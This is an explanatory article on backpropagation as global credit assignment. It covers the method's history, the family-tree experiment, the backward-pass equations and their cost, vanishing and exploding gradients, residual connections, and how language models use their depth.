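# Backpropagation as Global Credit Assignment and Its Effect on Learned Representations

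## What credit assignment is and how backpropagation came to solve it

Backpropagation is a method for computing how much each adjustable number in an artificial neural network contributed to the network's error. Nearly all modern networks, including the language models behind chatbots, are trained with it. A training program measures the error on some examples, runs backpropagation, shifts every adjustable number slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this with more examples.

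Backpropagation solves credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each part of a system contributed to an outcome so that the system can be improved. A chess player faces this problem after losing a forty-move game, and it arises in a network with billions of adjustable numbers after every wrong prediction. Ananthaswamy, in *Whose Fault Is it Anyway?*, remarks that what has to be assigned is really blame rather than credit. The problem also arises in brains. Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues note in *Backpropagation and the brain* that the cortex's many layers make it hard to determine how changing one synapse affects behaviour.

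### Units, weights and loss

A neural network consists of simple computing elements, called units, in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the answer, and any layers in between are hidden. Each connection from a unit *i* to a unit *j* further up has a strength, its weight. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used units that follow two equations:

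xⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢ wⱼᵢ

yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ))

Each unit computes its output in two steps. It first adds up the outputs of the units below, each multiplied by the weight on its connection, plus a bias, an extra weight that shifts the total up or down. It then passes the total through an S-shaped curve to get its output, or activation, which is between 0 and 1. Because the curve is smooth, a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output, and backpropagation depends on this.

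Training needs a single number for how wrong the network is. This number is the loss, and in the 1986 paper it is

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

where *y* is the activation of an output unit, *d* is the value it should have had, and the sum runs over all output units and all examples. For each weight one can ask how fast E would change if that weight moved slightly and the others stayed put. The list of these rates is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its own rate, recomputes the gradient at the new position, and repeats.

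### The trouble with hidden units

In a network without hidden units, credit assignment is easy. Every weight leads directly to an output unit, the training data give that unit's target value, and the difference between the target and the actual output shows which way to change the weight. But such networks can compute only a limited range of functions.

A network that decides whether a row of six on/off inputs is symmetrical about its centre needs an intermediate layer, because no single input is evidence either way and so no weighted sum of the inputs will work. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units on the 64 possible rows, and it had a solution after 1,425 sweeps through them. The weights into a hidden unit from mirror-image positions are equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical row sums to zero and a negative bias keeps the unit off. Within each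 half, the weights are in the ratio 1:2:4, which gives each of the eight possible half-rows a different total, so only a half-row's mirror image can cancel it. The second hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed, so any asymmetrical row switches on one of the two units, and that unit suppresses the output.

The training data contain inputs and correct outputs, but they don't specify what the hidden units should do. The learning procedure must determine when each hidden unit should be active, and Rumelhart and colleagues point out that this amounts to determining what the units should represent.

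Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s got stuck on this problem. Liu's essay *backstory of backpropagation*, which draws on interviews with the pioneers, describes how Frank Rosenblatt, who invented an early learning machine called the perceptron, usually wired the first layer at random, froze it, and trained only the second. In 1962 Rosenblatt also tried using rules of thumb to create error signals for the hidden units, and the phrase "back-propagating" errors comes from that attempt. The engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff trained a single unit by gradient descent, then spent years failing to train two layers together. Their units, like Rosenblatt's, jumped from off to on at a threshold. The slope of such a step is zero everywhere except at the jump, so there is no gradient to follow. It is still somewhat puzzling that nobody simply smoothed the step. Liu's first guess is bad luck, and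 the second is that people at the time believed real neurons were strictly all-or-nothing.

### A much-reinvented algorithm

The mathematics of backpropagation came from work on rounding errors. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, was studying how these errors add up in the final result of a long computer calculation. He needed to know how strongly the result depends on each intermediate value. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, explains that the solution is to start at the result and work backwards, finding every value's influence in a single pass by using the influence of the values computed from it.

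Backpropagation takes far less computation than the obvious way to get a gradient with respect to *n* numbers, which is to alter each in turn and rerun the calculation. That method takes about *n* + 1 runs. Griewank quotes the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe's observation that calculating a function and its gradient together, if done carefully, usually takes about 1.5 times as much computation as the function alone. The total is guaranteed to stay within a small fixed multiple of the function's own computation when the result is a single number, as a loss is.

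Linnainmaa did not promote the method as an efficient way to compute gradients, and did not publish on it in English until 1976. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, arrived at it independently around 1971 while trying, by Liu's account, to turn Freud's "psychic energy" into equations. His committee first doubted that it would work, then judged it too trivial for a thesis. He got his doctorate in 1974 by using it to fit a forecasting model of nationalism, and published an application to neural networks in 1982. That same year, the psychologist David Rumelhart rediscovered the method without knowing of Werbos's work. David Parker and Yann Le Cun independently found variants. When Rumelhart told Geoffrey Hinton about the idea, Hinton objected that it would get stuck in local minima (settings that every small change makes worse, although better ones exist elsewhere). He worked on a rival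 method for more than a year before returning to backpropagation.

Who invented backpropagation is disputed. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks*, credits Linnainmaa with the algorithm and Rumelhart's group only with showing experimentally that it can produce useful internal representations. Schmidhuber is a party to the dispute, but Hinton agrees with him on the main point. Synced (2020) quotes Hinton calling press reports that he invented backpropagation "completely wrong".

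Schmidhuber points out in his history that Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa were already training networks with many hidden layers in 1965, one layer at a time, by regression. If he is right that those layers also formed useful internal representations, then backpropagation has never been the only way to learn hidden features.

### The family-tree experiment

A representation is the pattern of activity that a layer produces for an input, treated as an encoding of that input. A feature is a property of the input that a unit, or a direction in the layer's activity (a fixed mixture of several units), responds to. The paper by Rumelhart and colleagues briefly describes the experiment that connected backpropagation to both ideas, and Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986) describes it at greater length.

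The family tree task uses two invented families of twelve people each, one English and one Italian. Their trees have the same shape, so Christopher and Penelope hold the same positions in the English tree as Roberto and Maria do in the Italian one. Together the trees contain 104 facts, expressed with twelve relationship words such as "father" and "niece". The network receives a person and a relationship and has to switch on the output for each person who fits. Given Colin and "has-aunt", for example, it has to switch on both of his aunts.

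The input has one unit for each person and one for each relationship. Hinton chose this encoding because it makes any two people equally different and doesn't indicate that Colin is English, young or male. The 24 person units connect to a group of 6 hidden units, so the later layers receive information about the input person only through those 6 units. The 12 relationship units connect to a separate group of 6. Both groups feed a central layer of 12 units, which feeds a layer of 6, which feeds 24 output units, one for each person.

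Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 sweeps, starting from small random weights, then examined the weights into the six person units. Unit 1 mostly separates English people from Italians. Most of the others ignore nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart get nearly the same code, and what the network learns about one family carries over to the other. Unit 2 encodes generation, and its activity is intermediate for the middle generation. Unit 6 encodes the branch of the family. None of these properties is explicit in the inputs or the outputs.

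No person unit encodes sex, even though the task involves relationships such as aunt and nephew. Hinton explains that each of the twelve relationship words already fixes the sex of the answer, so the sex of the first person adds no information. One of the six relationship units encodes only the sex of the answer. He argues that including "spouse" in the list would have created more pressure to encode the first person's sex, because it would then have helped narrow down the answer.

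This reasoning made backpropagation a theory of representation as well as a way to reduce error. In earlier demonstrations of sensible generalisation, the experimenter had built in the similarity by choosing similar patterns for similar concepts. Here the network learned the patterns during training. Hinton could also explain what makes a pattern good. Each unit divides the people into groups, and in a good set of units these divisions make the regularities of the domain easy to express. This account has testable consequences, one of which is the remark about "spouse".

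The evidence was still thin, because only four facts had been left out of training for testing. Hinton ran the whole procedure twice from different random weights, and one network got all four right while the other got three. Rumelhart and colleagues mention only the perfect run. The four cases were hard, though, because the correct answer had never occurred with that person during training, so a method that relied on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would have been biased against it. Hinton also admitted that he knew of no general theory of how a set of examples ought to generalise, and could only show that the results were sensible in particular domains.

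The features were tidy partly because Hinton shrank each weight by 0.2 per cent after every update, so that weights stayed large only where they kept reducing the error. He did this to make the weights easier to interpret, and noted that it is equivalent to adding a penalty on the sum of the squared weights to the loss.

With six units, inspecting the weights is enough. For larger networks, research on representations often uses two other tools, probes and ablation. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input, such as a person's generation, from a layer's activity while the network is frozen. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains the information in a form the classifier can extract, but the rest of the network may not use it. To test whether the network uses a unit, researchers ablate it by removing it or setting its activity to zero, then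 measure how the output changes.

### The gradient and the optimiser

Backpropagation, strictly speaking, ends once the gradient is known. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, point out that the word has two meanings, the method for calculating derivatives and the training algorithm that uses them to adjust the weights. The rule that turns a gradient into a change of weights is the optimiser, and Rumelhart and colleagues already described more than one. The simplest is

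Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

where ∂E/∂w is the weight's entry in the gradient and ε sets the size of the step. For their experiments they used

Δw(t) = −ε ∂E/∂w(t) + α Δw(t−1)

where *t* counts sweeps through the data and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous change carries over. Hinton compares the effect to a ball bearing rolling down a surface in a viscous liquid. Backpropagation supplies the same ∂E/∂w to both rules. From the same starting weights the two can still end in different places, and a difference in the resulting features would then be the optimiser's doing.

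The family-tree network has about 600 weights, and a researcher could get its gradient without backpropagation by changing each weight in turn and rerunning the network. Training this way would produce the same network, apart from small numerical errors, but would take hundreds of times as much computation. So backpropagation's effect on what a network represents comes from giving every layer the exact gradient of one final loss. Measuring that effect requires a comparison with training in which some layers get a different signal.

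In an interview that Liu quotes, Hinton describes an informal comparison of this sort from the 1980s. The task was to copy one active unit out of eight through a hidden layer of three. Hinton had been working on the Boltzmann machine, a network of on/off units with its own learning rule, in which the three hidden units have to take on the eight binary codes from 000 to 111. He ran backpropagation on the same problem and saw that the hidden weights did not have that structure. He concluded that the method was not much good, but then checked the error and found that it was zero.

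Backpropagation and the Boltzmann machine learned different codes for the same task with the same layer sizes. But backpropagation also used graded units where the Boltzmann machine used binary ones, so it is unclear from the anecdote whether the learning rule or the type of unit made the difference. The cause of the family-tree features is also unclear. Generation may have its own unit because this lowers the loss, because only six units were available to describe 24 people from two matching trees, or because an exact error signal reached those units from three layers up. Which properties of a representation come from the objective, which from the architecture and the data, and which from the way credit is assigned?

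## The backward pass step by step

In the forward pass of each training step, the network computes its output for an example. In the backward pass, the training program computes derivatives of the loss, working from the output back to the first layer. The only calculus this requires is the chain rule. If B changes twice as fast as A, and C changes three times as fast as B, then C changes six times as fast as A. If A also affects C by a second route, the rates of the two routes add.

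### The equations

The forward equations are the ones Rumelhart and colleagues used, here with the bias *b* written out and any smooth function *f* in place of their S-shaped curve:

xⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ yᵢ + bⱼ

yⱼ = f(xⱼ)

The program goes through the layers in order, because each layer's totals depend on the outputs of the layer beneath it.

The backward pass works with the error signal, which is the rate at which the loss changes with a unit's total input:

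δⱼ = ∂E/∂xⱼ

*How the backpropagation algorithm works*, a chapter of *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, explains δ by imagining a helpful demon who sits at one unit and can add a small amount to its total input. When δ is large, the demon can lower the loss a good deal by adding a small amount of the opposite sign, but it can do almost nothing when δ is close to zero.

For an output unit, the error signal follows directly from the loss, E = ½ Σ (y − d)². The loss changes with the unit's output at the rate yⱼ − dⱼ, and the output changes with the total at the rate f′(xⱼ), the slope of the curve at that point. So

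δⱼ = (yⱼ − dⱼ) f′(xⱼ)

A hidden unit *j* has no target, but it affects the loss only through the units *k* in the layer above. A small rise in xⱼ raises yⱼ by f′(xⱼ) times as much. That raises the total of unit *k* by a further factor of wₖⱼ, and the loss responds to that total at the rate δₖ, which the program already knows because it started at the top. Adding up over all the units above gives

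δⱼ = f′(xⱼ) Σₖ wₖⱼ δₖ

Backpropagation takes its name from this recursion. The forward pass uses the weight wₖⱼ to carry activity from *j* up to *k*, and the backward pass uses the same number to carry the error signal from *k* down to *j*. In matrix notation, the forward pass multiplies by the weight matrix W and the backward pass multiplies by its transpose Wᵀ, the same table of numbers with rows and columns swapped:

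δ = f′(x) ∘ Wᵀδ⁺

Here δ⁺ is the list of error signals one layer up, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry.

The last step goes from units to weights. The weight wⱼᵢ enters the calculation at only one place, where it multiplies yᵢ in the total xⱼ. Its gradient is therefore the error signal at its upper end times the activity at its lower end:

∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = δⱼ yᵢ

The gradient for the bias bⱼ is δⱼ. *Deep Learning* (2018), a tutorial for applied mathematicians, proves all these equations from the chain rule in about a page.

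A weight from a unit whose output is zero gets a gradient of zero, however large the error. A weight into a unit on a flat part of its activation curve gets a gradient close to zero. For the S-shaped logistic curve, the slope is yⱼ(1 − yⱼ), which is at most 0.25 and falls to about 0.01 when the unit's output is 0.99. The recursion multiplies by one such slope per layer, so the error signal can shrink severely as it passes back through a deep network.

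### Paths through the network

When the recursion is applied through every layer, the gradient for a weight is the sum over all paths from that weight to the loss, with each path contributing the product of the rates along its connections. If five layers of 100 units lie between a weight and a single output, there are ten billion such paths. The program doesn't have to list them, because the error signal δₖ already holds the sum over all paths from unit *k* to the loss, and the program reuses that sum for every path that reaches *k*. Each extra layer of 100 units therefore adds about 10,000 multiplications.

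In a network with a single output, each unit's error signal is the product of two factors. One is the global error, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, which is the same for every unit. The other is the unit's influence on the output, summed over all the paths between them. Balduzzi, Vanchinathan and Buhmann (2015) proved this in *Kickback cuts Backprop's red-tape* for rectifiers, units that output their total input when it is positive and zero otherwise.

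They also proved that each hidden unit's update is the same as gradient descent on a small local loss, in which the error signal is a number supplied from outside. On this view, backpropagation is a collection of local learners that the error signals "glue together". In the formula δⱼ yᵢ, the activity yᵢ is available at the connection, while δⱼ depends on the weights and activity of everything downstream. Any difference between backpropagation and a more local procedure must therefore come from δ.

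### What the program stores

Besides the current weights, the backward pass needs values from the forward pass. It uses the activity yᵢ to compute the weight gradients and the total xⱼ to compute the slope f′(xⱼ) for the recursion. The sample code in Neural Networks and Deep Learning therefore saves every layer's activations and totals in separate lists during the forward pass. Outside training, a network can discard a layer's activity once the next layer has used it, but during training the activity must stay in memory until the backward pass reaches that layer.

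*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) notes that, in the worst case, this storage grows in proportion to the number of operations in the forward pass. When memory is limited, programs can use checkpointing, which *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes as giving up some computational efficiency for better memory efficiency. A program might keep the activity of every tenth layer and recompute the nine layers in between when the backward pass reaches them. This takes nearly one extra forward pass and leaves the gradient unchanged.

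### What it costs

In a fully connected network, nearly all the computation in the forward pass is multiplying activities by weight matrices. The backward pass does two multiplications of the same size for each layer, so it takes about twice as much computation. One multiplies the error signals by the transposed weights to pass them to the layer below, and the other multiplies error signals by activities to get the weight gradients. The first layer needs only the second multiplication, because there are no units below it to receive an error signal.

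Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla, writing for Epoch AI, counted the operations in this way and then checked the result with a profiler, a tool that records what a program computes. They found a backward-to-forward ratio close to 2:1 for deep networks that process many examples at a time. The ratio falls towards 1:1 when most of the computation is in the first layer. It can reach 3:1 with small batches, because updating the weights, which they count as part of the backward pass, then takes a noticeable share of the computation. They warn that the profiler miscounts some operations.

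Other estimates differ, partly because they count different things. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* puts the total at roughly two forward passes, but it counts only the multiplication by transposed weights. For calculations in general, *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* gives a factor that is typically 2 to 3 and guaranteed to be at most 6, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a common range of 4 to 5. Wolfe's figure of 1.5 is lower than all of these.

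Testing each weight separately takes about one run per weight, so testing a million weights takes over 300,000 times as much work as three passes. The results would also be slightly wrong. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, points out that very small changes to a weight increase rounding error, while larger ones increase approximation error.

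Forward-mode differentiation avoids this inaccuracy. It computes the exact rate of change with respect to one weight, layer by layer, alongside the forward pass. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) notes that such a pass is less computationally demanding than a backward pass, since it doesn't store earlier results or reverse the flow of data. But each pass gives the derivative for only one weight (or one fixed combination of weights), so the whole gradient still takes about a million passes.

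Working backward takes less computation because there is only one loss. Each layer has a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, and the effect of an early layer on the loss is a product of these matrices. In a network with 1,000 units per layer, a program that starts at the loss keeps a list of 1,000 numbers and needs about a million multiplications to update it for each layer. A program that starts at the input and tracks every unit has to multiply two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices for each layer, which takes about a billion multiplications. If training had to track 1,000 separate losses, working backward would take 1,000 passes and lose its advantage.

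### A chain of three weights

A network with one unit per layer shows how the gradient for one weight depends on the other weights. Each unit multiplies its input by a weight, so every slope is 1. The input is 1, the first two weights are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, and the target is 3. The output is y = w₁w₂w₃, and the loss is ½(y − 3)². The table shows the backward pass for two values of w₃. In both cases, the first hidden unit has activity 0.5 and the second has activity 1.

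| | w₃ = −1 | w₃ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output y | −1 | 1 |
| Loss | 8 | 2 |
| Error signal at the output, δ₃ = y − 3 | −4 | −2 |
| Error signal at the second hidden unit, δ₂ = w₃δ₃ | 4 | −2 |
| Error signal at the first hidden unit, δ₁ = w₂δ₂ | 8 | −4 |
| Gradient for w₁ (δ₁ × 1) | 8 | −4 |
| Gradient for w₂ (δ₂ × 0.5) | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient for w₃ (δ₃ × 1) | −4 | −2 |

The output is too low in both cases. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it lowers w₁ when w₃ = −1 and raises w₁ when w₃ = 1. Both networks have the same input, target, first two weights and hidden activity, so the difference in direction comes only from w₃. The sign of w₃ is therefore needed to tell whether the first hidden unit should be more or less active.

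Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a rule, Kickback, that multiplies the global error by a unit's influence on the next layer and ignores all later layers. With w₃ = −1, Kickback would send the first hidden unit a signal with the wrong sign, −4 × 2 = −8 instead of the true +8. They prove that Kickback lowers the error, given small enough steps, if every unit's influence on the next layer is positive, but the last weight of −1 violates that condition.

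In larger networks too, a change in any layer directly alters the next update of every other layer. Lee (2026), in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, contrasts this with how a network computes an answer, where the first layer affects the third only through the second. Lee trained 512 five-layer networks with each of two optimisers to add numbers modulo 113. At many points in training, Lee copied a network, shifted the weights of one layer in the copy, and trained the copy and the original side by side.

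Early in training, the other layers responded weakly and in no stable order. Late in training, the neighbours of the pushed layer responded most, on average, and more distant layers responded less. This pattern appeared in almost every network trained with one optimiser and in more than nine in ten trained with the other. Sharing a loss therefore does not force layers to respond equally. The experiment covers one arithmetic task and leaves out the first layer, so it is uncertain how far the pattern extends.

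### When all the weights move at once

Each entry in the gradient assumes that the other weights stay fixed, but gradient descent changes all of them together. In the chain with w₃ = 1, a step of size 0.1 moves the weights to 0.9, 2.1 and 1.2, and the output becomes

0.9 × 2.1 × 1.2 = 2.268

Moving only w₁ would have raised the output by 0.8, moving only w₂ by 0.05, and moving only w₃ by 0.2. These add up to 1.05, so the first-order prediction is an output of 2.05. The remaining 0.218 of the increase comes from weights changing together, and most of it (0.16) comes from the interaction between w₁ and w₃.

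Here the interaction happens to help, because the target is 3. The loss falls from 2 to about 0.27, compared with about 0.45 at the first-order prediction of 2.05. With a step of 0.3, the interaction does harm. The first-order prediction of 4.15 overshoots the target but would still reduce the loss to 0.66. The actual output is 6.256, and the loss rises to 5.3, more than double its value before the step. The gradient is exact in both cases, but it doesn't determine how large a step is safe.

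Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, showed that the interactions have the form of a product. In the chain, the step of 0.1 multiplies the three weights by 1.8, 1.05 and 1.2, so it multiplies the output by 1.8 × 1.05 × 1.2 = 2.268. For a general layered network they proved, under some conditions on the units and the weight matrices, that the relative change in the output is at most a constant times

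(1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) … (1 + r_L) − 1

where r₁ to r_L are the relative changes in the L layers. A similar bound holds for the derivatives that the backward pass computes.

They tested this on networks with 2 and 16 layers that classified handwritten digits. At ten points in training they froze the network, moved the weights in all its layers against the gradient by various relative amounts, and measured the loss and the gradient again. Both changed roughly exponentially with the size of the move in the 16-layer network, while the change was much milder in the 2-layer network.

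Bernstein and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the gradient changes by no more than this product (without the constant). If that holds, a step against the gradient is certain to lower the loss as long as every layer's relative change stays below 2^(1/L) − 1, which is about 41 per cent for two layers and 4.4 per cent for sixteen. Larger steps may still lower the loss, as the step that raised w₁ by 80 per cent did.

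Interactions between layers also matter for training methods that use second derivatives. *Gathering and Exploiting Higher-Order Information when Training Large Structured Models* (2023) compares a method that includes these interactions with a version that needs less computation because it sets them to zero. In one configuration on an image-recognition network, training without the interactions diverged immediately, and the paper concludes that they should be taken into account.

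### Sensitivity and responsibility

Backpropagation assigns credit globally because it computes the exact derivative of a single network-wide loss with respect to every weight. No layer has its own target, and the calculation includes every path from a weight to the loss, however long. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, use "global gradient" in this sense and find that the largest networks still rely on global-gradient methods or closely related ones.

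The derivative is exact for the examples used to compute it. Those examples are usually a small random batch, so the derivative only estimates the gradient over all the training data. *Deep Learning* points out that a step based on a single example may raise the overall loss. Its example network, with 23 weights and biases and ten data points, took a million such steps to reduce the loss from 5.3 to 0.00073.

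The backward pass computes derivatives, which measure sensitivity to very small changes at the current weights. Sensitivity is narrower than responsibility, which one would test by ablating the unit. For this reason, the tutorial warns that calling δ an "error" is ambiguous, since it isn't clear how much blame a hidden unit deserves for a wrong output.

A weight can have a gradient of zero, and so receive no credit, even when the correct output depends on it. Suppose the last weight in the chain is 3. The output is then 3, the loss is zero and all three gradients are zero. Yet setting any one of the weights to zero would reduce the output to 0 and raise the loss to 4.5.

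With w₃ = 1, the gradients are −4, −1 and −2. The first weight has the largest gradient in magnitude because it is the smallest weight, so adding 0.1 to it is a bigger relative change. Setting any one of the three weights to zero raises the loss from 2 to 4.5, so the larger gradient does not mean that the first weight matters more than the others.

Multiplying each gradient by its weight gives the same product, −2, for all three weights. This equality also explains the conservation laws of joint training. The product gives an estimate of how much the loss would rise if any one weight were removed. The estimated increase is 2, fairly close to the true increase of 2.5. Gradient-based attribution methods rely on estimates of this kind.

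Such estimates are much worse for a unit at the flat end of its curve, because its gradient can be small whether or not the network depends on it. Take an S-shaped unit with an output of 0.99 and an outgoing weight of 5. It contributes 4.95 to the total of the unit above, so removing it could change the answer drastically. But the error signal passing back through it shrinks to about a twentieth of its size (5 × 0.0099), so gradient descent hardly changes its incoming weights.

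The gradient also does not reflect improvements that require changing several weights at once. If w₂ and w₃ are both zero, the output is 0 and the loss is 4.5, but all three gradients are zero because changing any one weight leaves the output at 0. Changing w₂ and w₃ together could lower the loss, but gradient descent never moves from this point, which is one reason training starts from small random weights instead of zeros.

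## How the error signal reaches early layers in deep networks

The error signal travels backward from the output to the first layer, and each layer it passes through rescales it. In a deep network these rescalings compound. If most of them shrink the signal, the early layers barely learn. If most of them enlarge it, the weight changes become so large that training breaks down. Researchers call these failures vanishing and exploding gradients.

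### A product of Jacobians

Write hₗ for the list of total inputs to the units in layer *l*, δₗ for the error signals there, and Jₗ for the Jacobian of hₗ₊₁ with respect to hₗ. In a network with 51 layers, the signal at the bottom is

δ₁ = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ … J₅₀ᵀ δ₅₁

With one unit per layer, each Jacobian is a single number. If all fifty Jacobians are 0.8, the error signal shrinks to 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.000014, of its original size. If they are all 1.2, it grows about 9,100-fold. Factors of 0.99 and 1.01 would multiply the signal by only 0.61 and 1.64, so at this depth the typical factor has to be very close to 1 to keep the signal near its original size.

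Making the step size 70,000 times larger might compensate for the small gradients in the first layer of the 0.8 network, but the steps would then be far too large for the weights near the output. Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, partly corrects for this difference between layers. When layers have many units, a Jacobian can also stretch some patterns of error signals while shrinking others.

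### Initialisation and normalisation

The starting weights determine how much each layer initially scales the error signal. Suppose every layer has *n* rectifiers, and the starting weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance *v*. On the backward pass, each unit adds up *n* products of a weight and an error signal, which multiplies the average squared signal by *nv*. About half the rectifiers are off and pass nothing back, so the factor per layer is *nv*/2, which equals 1 when *v* = 2/*n*.

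For layers of 100 units, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.14. Using 0.1 instead halves the squared signal at every layer, so the signal itself is about 33 million times smaller after 50 layers.

Good starting weights don't keep the network balanced once training has changed them. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 130 million weights, whose initial values were chosen to limit how much activity grows with depth. The variance of activity in its deeper layers still rose sharply after about 2,000 steps.

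Throughout training, layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a layer's activities and divides by their standard deviation, so the next computation gets inputs of a standard size. On the backward pass, it divides the error signal by the same standard deviation. If all the weights feeding into the layer double, the activities and their standard deviation double too, so the two changes cancel in the derivative passed to earlier layers.

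### Residual connections as gradient paths

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes h + g(h), where g is the part with weights, called the branch. Two such blocks in a row give

h₃ = h₁ + g₁(h₁) + g₂(h₁ + g₁(h₁))

The Jacobian of each block is the identity matrix I, which leaves a signal unchanged, plus the Jacobian G of its branch. Multiplying the two gives

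(I + G₂)(I + G₁) = I + G₁ + G₂ + G₂G₁

and the error signal at the bottom is therefore

δ₁ = δ₃ + G₁ᵀδ₃ + G₂ᵀδ₃ + G₁ᵀG₂ᵀδ₃

Each term is one path back through the network. The first is the identity path, which delivers an exact copy of δ₃ without multiplying it by any weight. Two others go through a single branch each. The last goes through both branches and is the only path a network without residual connections would have. However many blocks there are, each gets an exact copy through the identity path, so the signal can vanish only if the other paths cancel that copy.

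A residual network with 50 blocks has 2⁵⁰ paths, about a quadrillion. Suppose each branch multiplies the signal by 0.02. A network made of the branches alone would multiply the signal by 0.02⁵⁰, which is effectively zero, while the residual network multiplies it by 1.02⁵⁰, or about 2.7. The identity path contributes 1 of this total, the 50 paths through one branch together contribute another 1, and the 1,225 paths through two branches contribute 0.49. Nearly all the paths go through five or more branches, but these paths together contribute less than 0.01.

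Residual connections do not prevent the error signal from exploding. With branch factors of 0.2, each block multiplies the signal by 1.2, so it grows about 9,100-fold over 50 blocks. The branch factors have to be small, which is one reason networks combine residual connections with careful initialisation and normalisation.

The identity path also carries no information about the blocks it skips. In the chain of three weights, the correct direction to change the first weight depended on the sign of the third. A residual network still needs the longer paths so that an early block's update accounts for how later blocks transform its output.

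### Which layers lower the loss

A layer can receive a strong signal and still move in a way that raises the loss, because all the layers move at once and each gradient comes from a small batch of examples. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, proposed a way to measure this, Loss Change Allocation. For one training step, it splits the change in the loss among the weights:

E(after) − E(before) ≈ Σᵢ (∂E/∂wᵢ) Δwᵢ

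Each term is one weight's share of the change in loss. A weight "helped" if its share is negative and "hurt" if it is positive. The formula uses the gradient over the whole training set, although the step itself used only a batch.

Because the gradient changes during a step, Lan and colleagues average its values at the start, midpoint and end, weighted 1, 4 and 1, and subdivide the step if the error is still too large. In the chain with w₃ = 1, the step of 0.1 lowered the loss by 1.732. Using the starting gradient alone would credit the three weights with reductions of 1.6, 0.1 and 0.4, which total 2.1. Using the averaged gradient credits them with 1.244, 0.103 and 0.385, which total 1.732. Each share measures the effect of that weight's movement, so a weight that doesn't move has a share of zero.

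Lan and colleagues applied the method to small image classifiers and found that, on average, only 50 to 58 per cent of the weights helped at any given step. No group of weights was consistently useful. According to Uber's *Introducing LCA* (2019), a plain-language account of the work, the weights that helped most often in a 20-layer residual network did so on 53 per cent of steps, and those that helped least often did so on 48 per cent. Weights in this network reversed direction about every seven steps, apparently because they were oscillating across low points of the loss.

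Adding up the shares by layer showed that the first and last layers of the same residual network raised the loss over the whole of training, consistently across ten runs. A weak signal can't explain this for the last layer, which is right next to the loss. Lan and colleagues suspected a delay. With momentum of 0.9, the gradients behind an update are on average nine steps old, so a layer that lags slightly behind the others may keep receiving updates suited to a loss surface that has already changed.

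They tested this by lowering the momentum of only the last layer. As its delay decreased, the last layer helped more, almost linearly, while neighbouring layers began to hurt. Freezing the last layer at its random starting weights also improved the final loss. Freezing the first layer did not, because the other layers then helped less. The pattern depends on the network and the optimiser. In two networks that classified handwritten digits, every layer helped.

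Layers also tended to learn at the same time. For each digit in a three-layer network, Lan and colleagues marked the 20 training steps at which changes to each layer produced its largest peaks of improvement. All three layers peaked on the same step 9.4 times on average, compared with 0.4 times after they randomly shifted the layers' records by up to two steps. These experiments covered only small vision networks, so they don't establish that large language models train the same way.

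### How language models use their depth

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and pass it up through the layers. Each layer adds to this list the output of an attention branch, which brings in information from other tokens, and then the output of a feed-forward branch, which processes each token separately.

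The usual arrangement, Pre-LN, normalises only the copy of the stream that each branch reads, so the identity path runs straight through the layers. The older Post-LN normalises the stream itself after each addition, so the error signal has to pass through every normalisation. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, Post-LN worked about as well as Pre-LN at 130 million weights, but at 250 million its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was about 1,410, compared with 22 for Pre-LN.

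The clear path lets the error signal reach the early layers, but it also means that the late layers barely transform what passes through them. The stream grows as layers add to it, and normalisation divides a larger stream by a larger number. A late branch therefore responds less to a given change in the stream, and its term in the Jacobian shrinks. Sun and colleagues derive this under simplifying assumptions about the activity and weights, and show that in the pre-trained LLaMA2-7B the Jacobians of deep layers come close to the identity.

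A late layer could compensate by producing larger outputs. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) points out that weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, discourages this. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) adds that larger outputs make the residual stream grow faster, which weakens the gradients further.

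To find out how much the late layers contribute, Sun and colleagues removed one layer at a time from several Pre-LN models and tested each reduced model on multiple-choice questions. Removing an early layer lowered the score severely, while removing any of a wide range of deeper layers changed it little. BERT-Large, a Post-LN model, showed the opposite pattern. Two small models that differed only in the placement of normalisation showed the same contrast, which is better evidence that the placement causes the difference.

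Csordás and colleagues studied the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school maths problems for most of their measurements. Around the middle of the network, the size of each layer's addition relative to the residual stream drops sharply. Skipping a layer in the second half hardly alters what later layers compute and has almost no effect on the processing of later tokens, but it affects the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer does. The late layers seem to adjust next-token probabilities largely independently of one another.

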